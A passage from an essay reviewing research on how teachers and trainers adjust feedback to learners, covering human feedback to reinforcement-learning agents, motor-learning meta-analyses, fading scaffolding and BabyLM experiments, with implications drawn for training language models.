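The game itself encouraged this pattern, because it had only a few rules to teach and a rule described once also worked on later levels. Once the learner knew that pink squares were good and yellow ones bad, the teacher had little left to explain. The editor of the bridge reports, however, may need to explain something new when a new type of bridge comes up. The teachers returned to description on level six, which suggests that people readily start explaining again when they can see the learner struggling.

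### The same step after good and bad behaviour

People may also change their standards without changing the form of their feedback. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (lavish praise).

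Each dog made three walks. Its behavior matched its label on the first two, but every dog took the detour on the third. All the trainers therefore judged the same first step on the third walk, and only their previous experience with the dog differed.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

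People who had seen the dog do worse praised the detour, and everyone else criticised it. A trainer who judged by regret would have criticised it in all three groups, because a shorter route was available. The advantage model fits these results better, but not perfectly. It predicts feedback of zero for the alright dog, which was behaving as usual, and the most criticism for the good dog. But the alright dog got the lowest average mark, though the difference between these two groups was not significant. Perhaps people who had already watched the same detour twice were losing patience.

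Fatigue can't explain these results, because every trainer watched just three short walks. But the evidence that trainers praised the formerly bad dog is fairly weak, because individual marks varied widely and the average was only just significantly above zero. The evidence for a gap between that group and the other two is stronger.

In AI training, this could make scores collected over a long period inconsistent. If an editor's opinion of a summary depends on what she expects from the model, she may give five out of seven in the first month to a worse summary than one she gives five in the twelfth. A laboratory that pools those scores as if they were on one scale will teach its reward model that the two summaries are equally good. Asking her to compare two summaries side by side largely avoids the problem, because her expectations affect both equally.

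### Why trainers go quiet

Researchers noticed long before the dog experiment that people give artificial learners less feedback over time. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent that users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, began training in May 2000. The agent started conversations, played word games and introduced strangers to each other. Over five months it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, about one for every twenty actions. It learned the preferences of the few users who trained it most. But its average reward was a poor measure of its progress, because satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback of either kind.

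The decline isn't always steady. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes people training a TAMER agent under four conditions, some of which added competition or asked trainers to use facial expressions as well as keys. In all four, feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped sharply.

MacGlashan and colleagues mention two possible reasons for such declines: the agent's policy has improved, as the advantage model predicts, or the trainers are tired. The Cobot researchers saw another possible reason in their own data, that users get bored with behaviour they once enjoyed. The difference matters if the learner interprets silence, because a bored user, unlike a satisfied trainer, may want it to do something else.

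One way to separate them is to check whether feedback rises when a competent learner gets worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to deep neural networks, feedback declined as the agent approached the desired behaviour. It rose again when the agent occasionally forgot what it had learned, then almost stopped once the agent was behaving correctly. Like the teachers on level six of the robot game, these trainers still had the energy to respond when they saw a reason to.

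In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train TAMER agents to play Tetris and deliberately made some of the agents misbehave. In one group, the agent began to choose moves it had learned to rate as bad whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. In a second group, the agents misbehaved on a schedule copied from someone else's session, and in a third they always played as well as they could. Across all the trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. Among the 36 who had trained their agents well enough for a bad move to stand out, trainers in the first group gave more feedback than those in the third, but the difference was only marginally significant.

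Another experiment by the same researchers casts doubt on the idea that people reduce their feedback as a deliberate teaching strategy. They told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris agent, and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. They mainly expected the teachers to give less feedback once the agent seemed good enough. But neither the overall frequency of feedback nor its course over time differed significantly between the groups, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" in overall frequency by more than four to one. People reviewing a recording have no learner to make independent, so if both groups adjust in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something simple, such as a tendency to comment on what is surprising.

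So people do respond to the learner's behaviour, and fatigue can explain at most part of the drop in feedback. To measure how much, researchers could keep an agent's skill constant through a long session and track how quickly the number of comments falls.

### Whether the habit helps the learner

Teachers may settle into a pattern of feedback because it is convenient, and a learner may succeed in spite of it. Children, for instance, become fluent even though their parents stop correcting many of their errors, but they also learn from the other speech they hear. Morgan and colleagues calculated that reformulations contained only about 5% of the articles adults used, so the children heard nearly all their examples of "a" and "the" in other adult speech. If an editor stops correcting a summariser, it may have no other way to learn what she wants unless its training also includes good summaries.

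*DQN-TAMER* (2018) considers a person who stops giving feedback before the agent has finished learning. When the researchers stopped feedback at a set time, earlier algorithms learned less well, but the paper's own algorithm was less affected. It combines human feedback with rewards from the task itself, so the agent can keep learning after the person has gone.

More feedback doesn't always improve learning. The Tetris agents that misbehaved learned to play worse than those that always chose the move they rated highest, and the extra feedback they got from successful trainers didn't visibly help. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves mostly helps an agent distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, while it needs to distinguish the best move from the second best. The trainers may also have become frustrated and judged less carefully.

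*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests frequency more directly, on learning tasks for two kinds of robot. The best frequency depended on how proficient the agent already was, and a schedule that changed with proficiency performed better over the whole of training than any fixed one. This supports adjusting feedback to the learner, but not a general rule of starting with frequent feedback and tapering. Early feedback helped in most conditions, but too much of it delayed learning in all three conditions with one of the robots. The researchers also had to train agents at several fixed frequencies before they knew which schedule to use. A human trainer working with a single learner has no such trial runs, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing a schedule without them remains a problem.

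The robot game provides a test of contingent feedback. Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new human teachers. They also gave the same learners messages replayed from the earlier games between people. Those messages had been responses to someone else's play. Live teaching had no significant advantage overall, but its results improved relative to those from replayed messages as the levels went by. The best of the three learners averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score with live teachers and 38.2% with replayed messages, while human learners averaged 44.3%.

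This is modest support for responding to what a learner has just done. It does not show that moving from description to evaluation helps, because the replayed messages came from teachers who had made that same move. A separate test raises some doubt that it does. When the best artificial learner received only one kind of message, picked at random from all the games, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with evaluations and 31.7% with imperatives. Descriptions were therefore more useful on average, even though teachers used them less over time. Evaluation might still be better late in training, when the learner already knows the rules, but testing this would require giving equally skilled learners different kinds of feedback at that stage.

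How far these habits carry over to language models depends on who decides when to give feedback. In the Reddit experiment, Stiennon and colleagues decided how many comparisons to collect, so a judge could not gradually give less feedback. If she got tired, she would still pick a summary, but with less care, and no one could tell from the number of labels.

People who rate a chatbot's answers voluntarily are more like the users of LambdaMOO. If they too stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, a company can't assume that a fall in positive ratings means a fall in quality. Its training data will also come increasingly from people who still have complaints and from the few who enjoy rating things. Isbell and colleagues had their agent learn separate preferences for each user and combine the preferences of whoever was in the room, so that its most devoted trainers could not decide how it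 treated everyone else.

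## Experiments on reducing help and feedback for human learners

Teachers tend to give less feedback as their learners improve, perhaps only out of convenient habit, but research on physical skills offers a reason to do it on purpose. In 1984 the psychologists Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis: feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but weakens later performance without feedback, because learners come to depend on it. If a tennis coach calls out where every serve lands, her pupil doesn't need to watch the ball or notice how a good swing feels, so he may serve well only while she is there.

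*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six people who teach cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). One described a similar problem: novices keep a regular rhythm while a metronome is running, but drift soon after it stops. But these novices might have drifted just as much if they had never heard a metronome. To show that the help did harm, an experiment needs a second group that practises with less help, and a later test in which neither group gets any.

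### Balancing with four amounts of feedback

In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024) asked 60 young adults to stand on a seesaw and keep it level for 30 seconds at a time, over 12 practice trials. On trials with feedback, a screen showed the person's balance as a moving line, next to a red line that marked perfect balance. One group saw the lines on every trial, another on two-thirds of trials, another on one-third, and the last on none. Everyone took the same test without feedback before practice, straight after it and 24 hours later.

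Only the people who had feedback on 67% of the trials kept the seesaw significantly steadier after practice than before, both on the same day and on the next. Those who had feedback on every trial did not improve, and they got worse overnight. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues conclude that the guidance hypothesis is right and that 67% is a better frequency than the other three they tested.

The data don't support a claim that strong. The pattern of change over time differed across the groups, but no two groups differed significantly on any test. With about 15 people in each, one group could easily stand out by chance. The feedback also appeared during the movement, so people could steer by the line on the screen, which probably makes them more dependent on feedback than a score shown after the attempt would.

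### What the pooled experiments show

Textbooks on physical skills teach the guidance hypothesis as a basic principle. McKay, Hussien and colleagues tested it in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (2021), which covered 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, shortly afterwards or on delayed tests. The effect also did not change significantly between practice and the delayed tests, although the hypothesis predicts that constant feedback helps during practice but hurts performance on delayed tests.

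A second analysis, whose researchers registered their plan in advance, is *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*. It covers 37 studies with 1,145 participants and measures the effect as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average with reduced feedback}-\text{average with constant feedback}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

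with a small correction for sample size. A positive $g$ favours reduced feedback. It was 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on tests about a day later. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.21 means that the average person who practised with reduced feedback would beat about 58% of those who had constant feedback. The rise from 0.06 to 0.21 is in the direction that Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter predicted. But it was far from significant (p = 0.47), so a change of that size would turn up by chance nearly half the time if the delay made no real difference.

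The experiments were too small to test the guidance hypothesis, so these analyses don't refute it. The 37 studies averaged 31 participants, or about 15 per group if there were two groups. With groups that size, a difference must be about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.21, fewer than one in ten such experiments will detect it, and those that do will overstate it more than threefold. A reliable test would need more than 350 people per group. If journals also prefer significant results, most published estimates will be exaggerated.

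Missing data add to the problem. The second analysis identified 74 eligible articles, but most did not report the numbers needed to include them. Even after requests to the original researchers and measurements of some results from printed graphs, only half of the literature was usable.

The evidence from children is no clearer. *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* (van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies of skills such as throwing, eight of them on feedback frequency, and rated all 13 as low in quality. The results on how frequency affected accuracy mostly conflicted or were missing. The review found "limited" evidence, its term for the support that a single weak trial provides, that constant feedback produced better movement on later tests.

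"Reducing feedback" is also ambiguous. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) distinguish the absolute frequency of feedback, the number of times the learner receives it, from its relative frequency, the share of attempts that receive it. Suppose two people each make 100 attempts, and one gets feedback on all of them and the other on half. The second person has also received feedback 50 fewer times, so both frequencies are lower. To give her feedback 100 times at the same relative frequency, the experimenter must let her make 200 attempts, which doubles her practice. A laboratory with money for 10,000 human judgments must similarly choose how many of a model's answers to spread them over.

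### Letting the learner decide

A coach who doesn't know how much feedback to give could let the learner ask for it. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic 1997 experiment in which Janelle and colleagues had 48 people throw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. One group could ask at any time for a video of their throw, with advice on its worst fault. Each person in that group had a "yoked" partner in a second group, who received feedback at the same points in practice without asking. A third group got a summary after every five throws, and a fourth got only the result of each throw.

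On a later test, the people who had chosen their own feedback threw more accurately and with better form than everyone else. The amount of feedback can't explain their lead over the yoked group, because both groups had the same amount. Some psychologists think choice motivates people by giving them a sense of control. Others think learners ask for feedback when it is most informative. To separate these explanations, experimenters have offered choices that carry no information, such as the colour of a golf ball. Some found that even these choices improved learning, but others could not repeat the result.

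The benefit may be too small to need an explanation. Across 52 experiments with 2,061 participants, McKay, Yantha and colleagues found an average advantage of $g$ = 0.44 for learners who had some choice, but only published studies showed it, not unpublished theses. When the researchers corrected for the selective publication of significant results, their estimate fell to 0.107. McKay (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, makes the same criticism of experiments that try to improve learning by raising people's expectations of success.

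Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from 29 studies with 1,147 participants. They estimated the advantage of choosing one's own feedback at 0.63 on retention tests and 0.68 on tests with a changed task, but they detected publication bias in both sets of results. Leaving out one study at a time barely changed the averages, so no single study is responsible for the advantage. This check can't correct for unpublished experiments, though, so the corrected estimate is more believable.

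It also agrees with a larger experiment. St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, taught 228 people to swing a lever out to exactly 40 degrees in 225 milliseconds and back again, without seeing their arm. Everyone made 72 practice swings and got feedback on 24 of them. Half chose which 24, and each of the others got feedback on the same swings as someone who had chosen. A day later, the advantage of choosing was 0.05, and the results were inconsistent with any benefit above about 0.23. Choosing also did not make people feel more motivated or more in control.

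The content of the feedback mattered more. The feedback gave some participants the exact size and direction of their error, and others only its direction, such as "too far". Both groups improved and were still better the next day. In a separate experiment, people heard only "hit" or "miss", and they did not improve. Anything other than exactly 40 degrees was a miss, and these 76 people hit the distance target six times in about 5,500 practice swings. When they did get feedback on distance, it was almost always "miss", however close the swing had been, so they couldn't tell from it which swings were better. Counting near misses as hits might have helped them learn.

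The weak results for learner choice don't count against methods that collect human judgments where a reward model is uncertain, because those methods calculate how informative an answer is likely to be, while a person choosing when to get help or feedback has to guess.

### Explanations that beginners need and experts don't

The case for giving advanced learners fewer explanations is much stronger. *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *Learning and Instruction*, combined 176 results from 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505, where d is a measure much like $g$), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would outscore about 69% of novices with low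 support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support would outscore about 67% of those with high support.

Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Learning and the Brain's summary of the meta-analysis for teachers, reports that the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. It also warns that prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees, so teachers can't use the averages to decide when to reduce support.

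Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time:

1. A novice electrician looks at a wiring diagram and sees dozens of separate symbols. Without guidance, she has to search for a way to make sense of them, which leaves little capacity for learning.
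2. An explanation next to each part of the diagram tells her where to look and what to do, so she can skip the search.
3. With practice, she stores common arrangements in long-term memory and recognises each as a single item.
4. If the explanations are still there, she reads them anyway and matches them against what she already knows. This takes up working memory that she could have used to learn something new.

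Most studies of the effect compare beginners with other people who know more. Kalyuga and two colleagues instead trained the same people over several weeks and compared teaching methods at different stages. The table gives the advantage of the method with more support, in standard deviations.

| More support compared with less | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with written explanations, or diagram alone (fault-finding test) | +1.89 | −0.88 |
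| Animated diagram with narration, or diagram alone | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Solved examples of relay programs, or problems to solve | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| Solved examples of circuit equations, or free exploration | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Solved examples of circuit equations, or problems to solve | −0.26 | −0.75 |

In every row, support became less useful as people learned. The solved examples of relay programs still had a slight advantage at the end, so support didn't always become harmful. In the last row, the trainees already knew something about the task when they started, which may be why the examples never helped them. These were small experiments on narrow technical tasks, but the trainees also rated the diagram alone as easier to learn from once they were experienced, as the working-memory explanation predicts.

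In a 2005 experiment covered in Kalyuga's review, Reisslein had engineering students move from studying solved examples to solving problems themselves, either slowly or quickly. Novices did better with the slow change, by 1.30 standard deviations, while students who knew more did better with the quick one, by 0.47, so no single timetable would have suited all of them.

These results are consistent with the disappointing evidence on feedback frequency. They come from experiments that vary how much help learners get with a task, such as explanations and solved examples, while the frequency experiments vary how often learners are told how well they did. For an editor training a model to summarise bridge inspections, the expertise reversal effect would be a reason to try cutting a page of instructions on how to read the reports, but not a reason to mark fewer summaries.

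### Fading by timetable and fading in response

If learners need less support as they improve, a teacher can withdraw it on a fixed timetable or when each learner shows she is ready. Dong and colleagues tested a fixed timetable using a CPR manikin they built. An air cylinder in its chest made pressing easier when compressions were too shallow and harder when they were too deep. A headset projected a coloured ring onto the chest to show the depth and rhythm.

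Twelve people, mostly medical students, had this help at full strength in all three rounds of practice. Another twelve had full help only in the first round. In the second, the ring appeared only if their performance slipped badly, and the cylinder intervened more weakly. In the third, they got only flashing text warnings and an occasional single push. Everyone then took a test without help, and a second one 30 days later. Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1.

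| Test without help | Constant help: depth, rate | Fading help: depth, rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after practice | 0.818, 0.851 | 0.785, 0.826 |
| 30 days later | 0.730, 0.779 | 0.748, 0.797 |

This is the reversal that the guidance hypothesis predicts, and all four differences were significant. But after a month, the fading group was ahead by less than 0.02 on both measures, and each group had only 12 people. Dong and colleagues call their schedule adaptive, although everyone moved to the next stage after one round, whether or not they had improved. Help within the later stages did respond to mistakes. The experiment therefore compares reducing help on a timetable with keeping it constant, and can't show whether waiting until each learner is ready would be better.

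Like Pea, they distinguish training from assistance. Someone who will have to perform CPR alone should practise with help that fades, but a device that guides a rescuer during a real emergency should keep doing so.

Contingent help was the subject of another experiment in 2026. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults write three short Python programs, each with a different AI tutor. One tutor answered any question and wrote code on request. One only asked questions, and gave way if the learner gave up or stayed stuck for too long. The contingent tutor broke each task into decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, and gave help in steps:

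1. It named the decision and pointed to where the answer could be found.
2. If that failed, it asked again with a specific hint.
3. If that failed too, it worked through a similar but smaller problem.
4. After that, it made the decision itself and moved on to the next one.

As soon as the learner made use of the help, the tutor went back to step 1.

| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Contingent help |
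|---|---|---|---|
| Effort reported by learners (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or program | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave away the whole answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

The contingent tutor did much of the work, but in pieces, and usually after the learner had made the relevant decision. Learners tried as hard with it as with the tutor that only asked questions, and were less frustrated. Hou and colleagues did not test what anyone had learned, and effort is a poor substitute for that test because people can work hard at something and forget it. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that could not write code both raised students' scores on the task but not their knowledge.

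Their records show how hard it is to know when to fade help. The tutor returned to its lightest help 551 times, and the researchers classified what the learner had done just before 515 of them. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In most of the other cases, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without replying. The tutor later had to make 28.8% of the unsettled decisions itself when the learner's message concerned the decision at hand, and 40.3% when it concerned something else. A long explanation was no better than a bare claim to have finished as a sign that the learner was ready for less help. That may be because people who say they have finished also stop asking for help, which would make fading look more successful than it was.

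Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, compared the two kinds of fading, once in a laboratory and once in a classroom. Their software removed solved steps either on a fixed schedule or as each student showed that he understood them. Both experiments gave some evidence that students learned more when the fading followed their understanding. But in the large replication with three-year-olds and wooden blocks, contingent help was no better than the alternatives. Hou and colleagues also mention a study in which highly contingent support raised achievement only if teachers gave help infrequently.

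The yoked design from the tennis-ball experiment would make a stricter test. Each learner with contingent fading would have a partner who lost the same help at the same points in practice, however well the partner was doing. Both would get the same amount of help, so any difference in what they learned would come from matching the help to the learner. This test would be easier to run on AI systems than on students, because a laboratory can start with two identical copies of a model.

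A trainer of AI systems also has a better way to decide when to fade help than a tutor, who has to guess from a student's messages whether she has understood. The trainer can briefly withdraw the help, have the model attempt the task a hundred times, and restore the help if the pass rate is too low. This test need not affect the model's training.

### Which causes have a counterpart in a network

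Whether these results should change how people train AI depends on what caused them. Psychologists have proposed limited working memory, dependence and motivation as explanations, and these fit a trained network to very different degrees.

Working memory has at best a loose counterpart in an AI learner. When an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters after a score, the network doesn't have to hold the score in memory while comparing it with what it has already learned. A redundant score wastes money and computation, but it shouldn't interfere with learning in the way Kalyuga describes. The prompt is closer to working memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and instructions it no longer needs take up space and may distract it. The editor could check whether her page of instructions has this effect by running the model with and without it, which would give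 her better evidence than experiments on electricians.

Learners can become dependent on some kinds of help. Suppose a model is trained to summarise 300-page inquiry reports, and in every training task someone has already marked the chapters that matter. The model may become very good at summarising marked chapters but never learn to find the important chapters itself. The marks are part of its input, just as the line on the screen was part of what people on the seesaw could see. In this case the trainer has good reason to phase out the marks, or at least to mix in tasks without them.

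In ordinary RLHF, the policy never receives its score as input, and what it has learned from the score remains after scoring stops. The model therefore can't rely on its next score the way a tennis player relies on his coach's next call, and giving fewer scores would not make it more independent. But a model could come to rely on an editor's comments if it reads them and then revises its draft. If it always gets to revise during training, it could learn to submit a careless first draft.

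On the first test without help in the CPR experiment, learners who had received constant help did better than those whose help had been faded. They fell behind only during the following month. The first test, taken straight after practice, is the closer comparison for a network with fixed parameters, because such a network doesn't forget. The later result might be relevant if developers go on to train the model on other tasks, which can overwrite what it has learned, but the experiment on people can't show whether fading protects a network against that.

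Motivation has the weakest counterpart in AI training. A frustrated student can leave, but a network can't, and the training algorithm applies each update whether the feedback is praise or criticism. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when they had the option. Even in people, feedback can affect motivation without affecting learning. In the lever experiment, those who were told only the direction of their error felt less competent than those who were told its exact size, but they learned just as well.

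The clearest parallel to training a network is the group of lever participants who were told only whether they had hit or missed. They got feedback as often as the other participants, but their feedback on distance was nearly always "miss", so it didn't show them how to improve. A network that gets the same score for every attempt has the same problem, which is another reason for the editor to give a beginner some credit for a vague mention of the cracked bearing.

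## Experiments with small language models trained like children

Experiments on tennis players and electricians apply to AI training only by analogy. Some researchers have tested feedback on AI more directly. They train small language models on about as many words as a child hears, give otherwise identical models different feedback, and compare what the models learn.

Most of these experiments are meant to answer questions about children. Parents mix praise, questions and corrections in the same conversation, so recordings can't show which of these helps. An experimenter could separate their effects only by controlling what a child hears for years. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi call this ethically problematic in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026). Researchers can't study animals instead, because there is no animal model for language, as Fourtassi points out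 in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (2026).

These models train on far less text than large ones. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child has heard between 100 million and a billion words by the age of 13, while large models train on around ten trillion. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In 2025 its organisers added an interaction track, in which a student model could also learn from a larger teacher model. Under the rules in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the teacher could score, comment on or rewrite the student's text, but could not pass on its internal probabilities.

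The teachers in these experiments are other language models, or reward models trained on transcripts of real parents. No person watched a student model and decided what it needed. The results can therefore show how a network responds to a kind of feedback, but not whether people would give that feedback well.

### A reward that expects more as training goes on

Parents celebrate a baby's first words but would worry if a much older child still spoke that way. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) uses a reward based on this idea to train a small student network that starts with random parameters.

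1. The student received the first five tokens of a sentence (a token is a word or part of a word) and completed it. Ma and colleagues call this a trial.
2. The teacher, a network of the same design that had already trained for 100,000 steps, completed the same five tokens. This was the demonstration.
3. A third model estimated the "age" of each text, which is the training step at which the teacher network had typically produced such text when it was itself learning.
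4. The training algorithm adjusted the student using both texts and their rewards.

If the student is at step $n$ and the text is typical of step $n'$, the reward is

$$r=\log\frac{n'}{n}$$

With base-10 logarithms, text that normally appears around step 5,000 earns a student $\log 10=1$ if the student writes it at step 500, 0 at step 5,000, and −1 at step 50,000. The students in the experiment stopped at step 10,000, so the lowest score this text could earn was $\log 0.5$, or about −0.3.

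The standard rises with the number of training steps, $n$, regardless of the student's skill, so it only resembles marking for improvement. A student that has fallen behind faces the same standard as one that is ahead. Because $\log(n'/n)$ equals $\log n'-\log n$, the trial and the demonstration lose the same amount at any given step, and the teacher's text beats the student's by the same margin as it would under a fixed standard. For a COACH learner, an equal shift makes no difference on average. It might matter more here, because the student didn't write the demonstrations. But Ma and colleagues used the rising standard in all their interactive conditions, so their comparisons can't show whether it helped.

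Ma and colleagues tested what trials and demonstrations each contribute. One student model only predicted the next word in ordinary text. The others did this for three of every four training steps, and on the fourth they learned from trials, demonstrations or both. The researchers measured how soon each student learned a word. As a model trains, it gives a word a higher probability in the places where the word occurs, so the word becomes less surprising. The first number in each cell of the table is the training step at which this surprise had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The second is an average over thresholds from 50% to 95% of that fall. The paper reports logarithms, which the table converts to steps.

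| Training | BabyLM text, common words | BabyLM text, children's early words | Books, common words | Books, children's early words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 870 / 1,510 | 850 / 1,550 | 790 / 1,380 | 1,000 / 1,820 |
| With trials | 790 / 1,580 | 720 / 1,480 | 930 / 1,620 | 1,120 / 2,000 |
| With demonstrations | 400 / 1,410 | 300 / 1,200 | 320 / 1,120 | 460 / 930 |
| With both | 130 / 890 | 130 / 740 | 130 / 790 | 290 / 1,290 |

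Scoring the student's own attempts made little difference, and with the books it slowed learning. Demonstrations more than halved the time to the first threshold. Using both was fastest in seven of the eight comparisons. For children's early words in the books, demonstrations alone took fewer steps on the averaged measure (930 against 1,290).

The extra text in the demonstrations doesn't explain the gain. Ma and colleagues trained another student on the teacher's and student's sentences by ordinary prediction, without rewards, and it learned at almost the same rate as the student trained only on the corpus.

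Students with both trials and demonstrations learned many words early, but the prediction-only students had caught up by the strictest threshold. On a set of language-understanding tests, the final models trained on BabyLM text averaged 67.5 with interaction and 67.2 without. Perhaps the teacher could have stopped partway through without hurting the final results, but no condition tested this. The saving of several hundred steps is also less impressive when the teacher's own 100,000 steps are counted.

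An appendix to the paper reports tests that varied how often the interactive steps occurred. The benefit held with two, three or four ordinary steps for each interactive one. With equal numbers of both, training became unstable and the final model was poor, so a learner can get too much of this feedback. However, each run kept the same ratio throughout, so the tests don't show whether the ratio should change as the learner improves.

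### A teacher whose language grows harder

A teacher can also adapt the difficulty of their own language. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried this with a student model that had trained on 100 million words and conversed poorly. When asked what it liked to do in summer, it answered "What's the matter?" and then wrote both sides of an argument.

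In the first experiment, the student model continued a telephone conversation and a much larger teacher model wrote a better version of its reply, which is a correction in the sense used for the bridge summaries. The training algorithm then made the teacher's version more probable and the student's less so. After each of five rounds, the improved student wrote new replies, so the feedback stayed close to its current behaviour.

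Training with the better of two preference algorithms raised the base model's average score on the BabyLM tests from 28.5 to 30.9, and its score on one of them, a grammar test, from 70.5% to 75.7%. But a version built to handle longer stretches of text averaged only 27.3 after the same kind of training, so the choice of set-up mattered at least as much as the feedback. People who judged a handful of conversations found most of them grammatical, but thought the student model's replies were often inappropriate or incoherent.

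The second experiment used a different teacher, a chatbot whose language the researchers could set to a level on the European scale for foreign-language learners. One student's teacher went from A2 (elementary) to C2 (near-native) over five rounds, while another's went through the levels in reverse. The students' final averages were 30.727 and 30.728.

On a separate measure of how well each student's sentences connected, the student whose teacher grew harder finished ahead, 0.465 to 0.399. One round earlier the scores were 0.465 and 0.458, so nearly all of the gap came from the other student's drop in the last round. Rounds after the first also seemed to matter little. With the teacher that grew harder, the test average was 30.98 after one round and fell slightly in every later round.

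The experiment doesn't show that a teacher needn't fit her language to the learner, because neither schedule responded to the student. The teacher moved to the next level after each round, whatever the student could do, so it could match the student's zone of proximal development only by luck. The two teachers may also have differed little in practice. Each controlled its level by writing several replies and picking the most suitable, but Salhan and colleagues had it write only five each time, while the method's designers had used twenty.

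### Rewards taken from parents' reactions

Even when parents don't correct a faulty sentence, their reactions may show that something was wrong with it. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The parent only wanted to know what the child had said, but if parents say "Hm?" more often after faulty sentences, a learner could treat it as mild criticism.

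In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi tested whether parents' requests for clarification are a good enough signal to learn grammar from. They trained language models on speech addressed to children, and a reward model on real conversations to predict which sentences would make a parent ask for clarification. They then trained the language models to avoid such sentences, after which the models produced more grammatical sentences.

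Liu and colleagues used the same method to compare several reactions. They first trained student models on 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of parents' speech from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. They then trained each student with a reward model for a single kind of reaction. A separate program, trained on people's judgments of child speech, checked the grammar of the students' sentences. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a sentence was grammatical, compared with a model trained only on the parents' speech.

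| The reward model favours sentences to which a parent would | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| reuse the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| not ask for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| give an acknowledgment ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| respond warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| reply with something close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

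All of these effects were statistically significant except the two for acknowledgments. Parents are more likely to reuse a child's sentence pattern when it is correct because they are competent speakers, not because they are trying to teach.

The last signal did harm, and this may have been because the reward model learned to favour mistakes. Liu and colleagues had expected parents to understand well-formed sentences better, and to stay on topic when they understood the child. But parents also stay very close to the child's meaning when they reformulate a mistake. A company that reads its users' reactions could make the same error, because a user who restates a chatbot's answer in better words is on topic but may be correcting it.

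Warm responses instead made the student's sentences longer, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Rewards for closeness in meaning made its vocabulary more varied. If children use these signals at all, they may learn something other than grammar from them.

Every effect in the table except the one for acknowledgments was smaller in the students that had read more. This might mean feedback matters less to a better learner. But the harmful effects shrank along with the helpful ones, so perhaps the same amount of reward training changes a more practised model less. Two amounts of reading are too few to establish a trend.

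### Better sentences, same test scores

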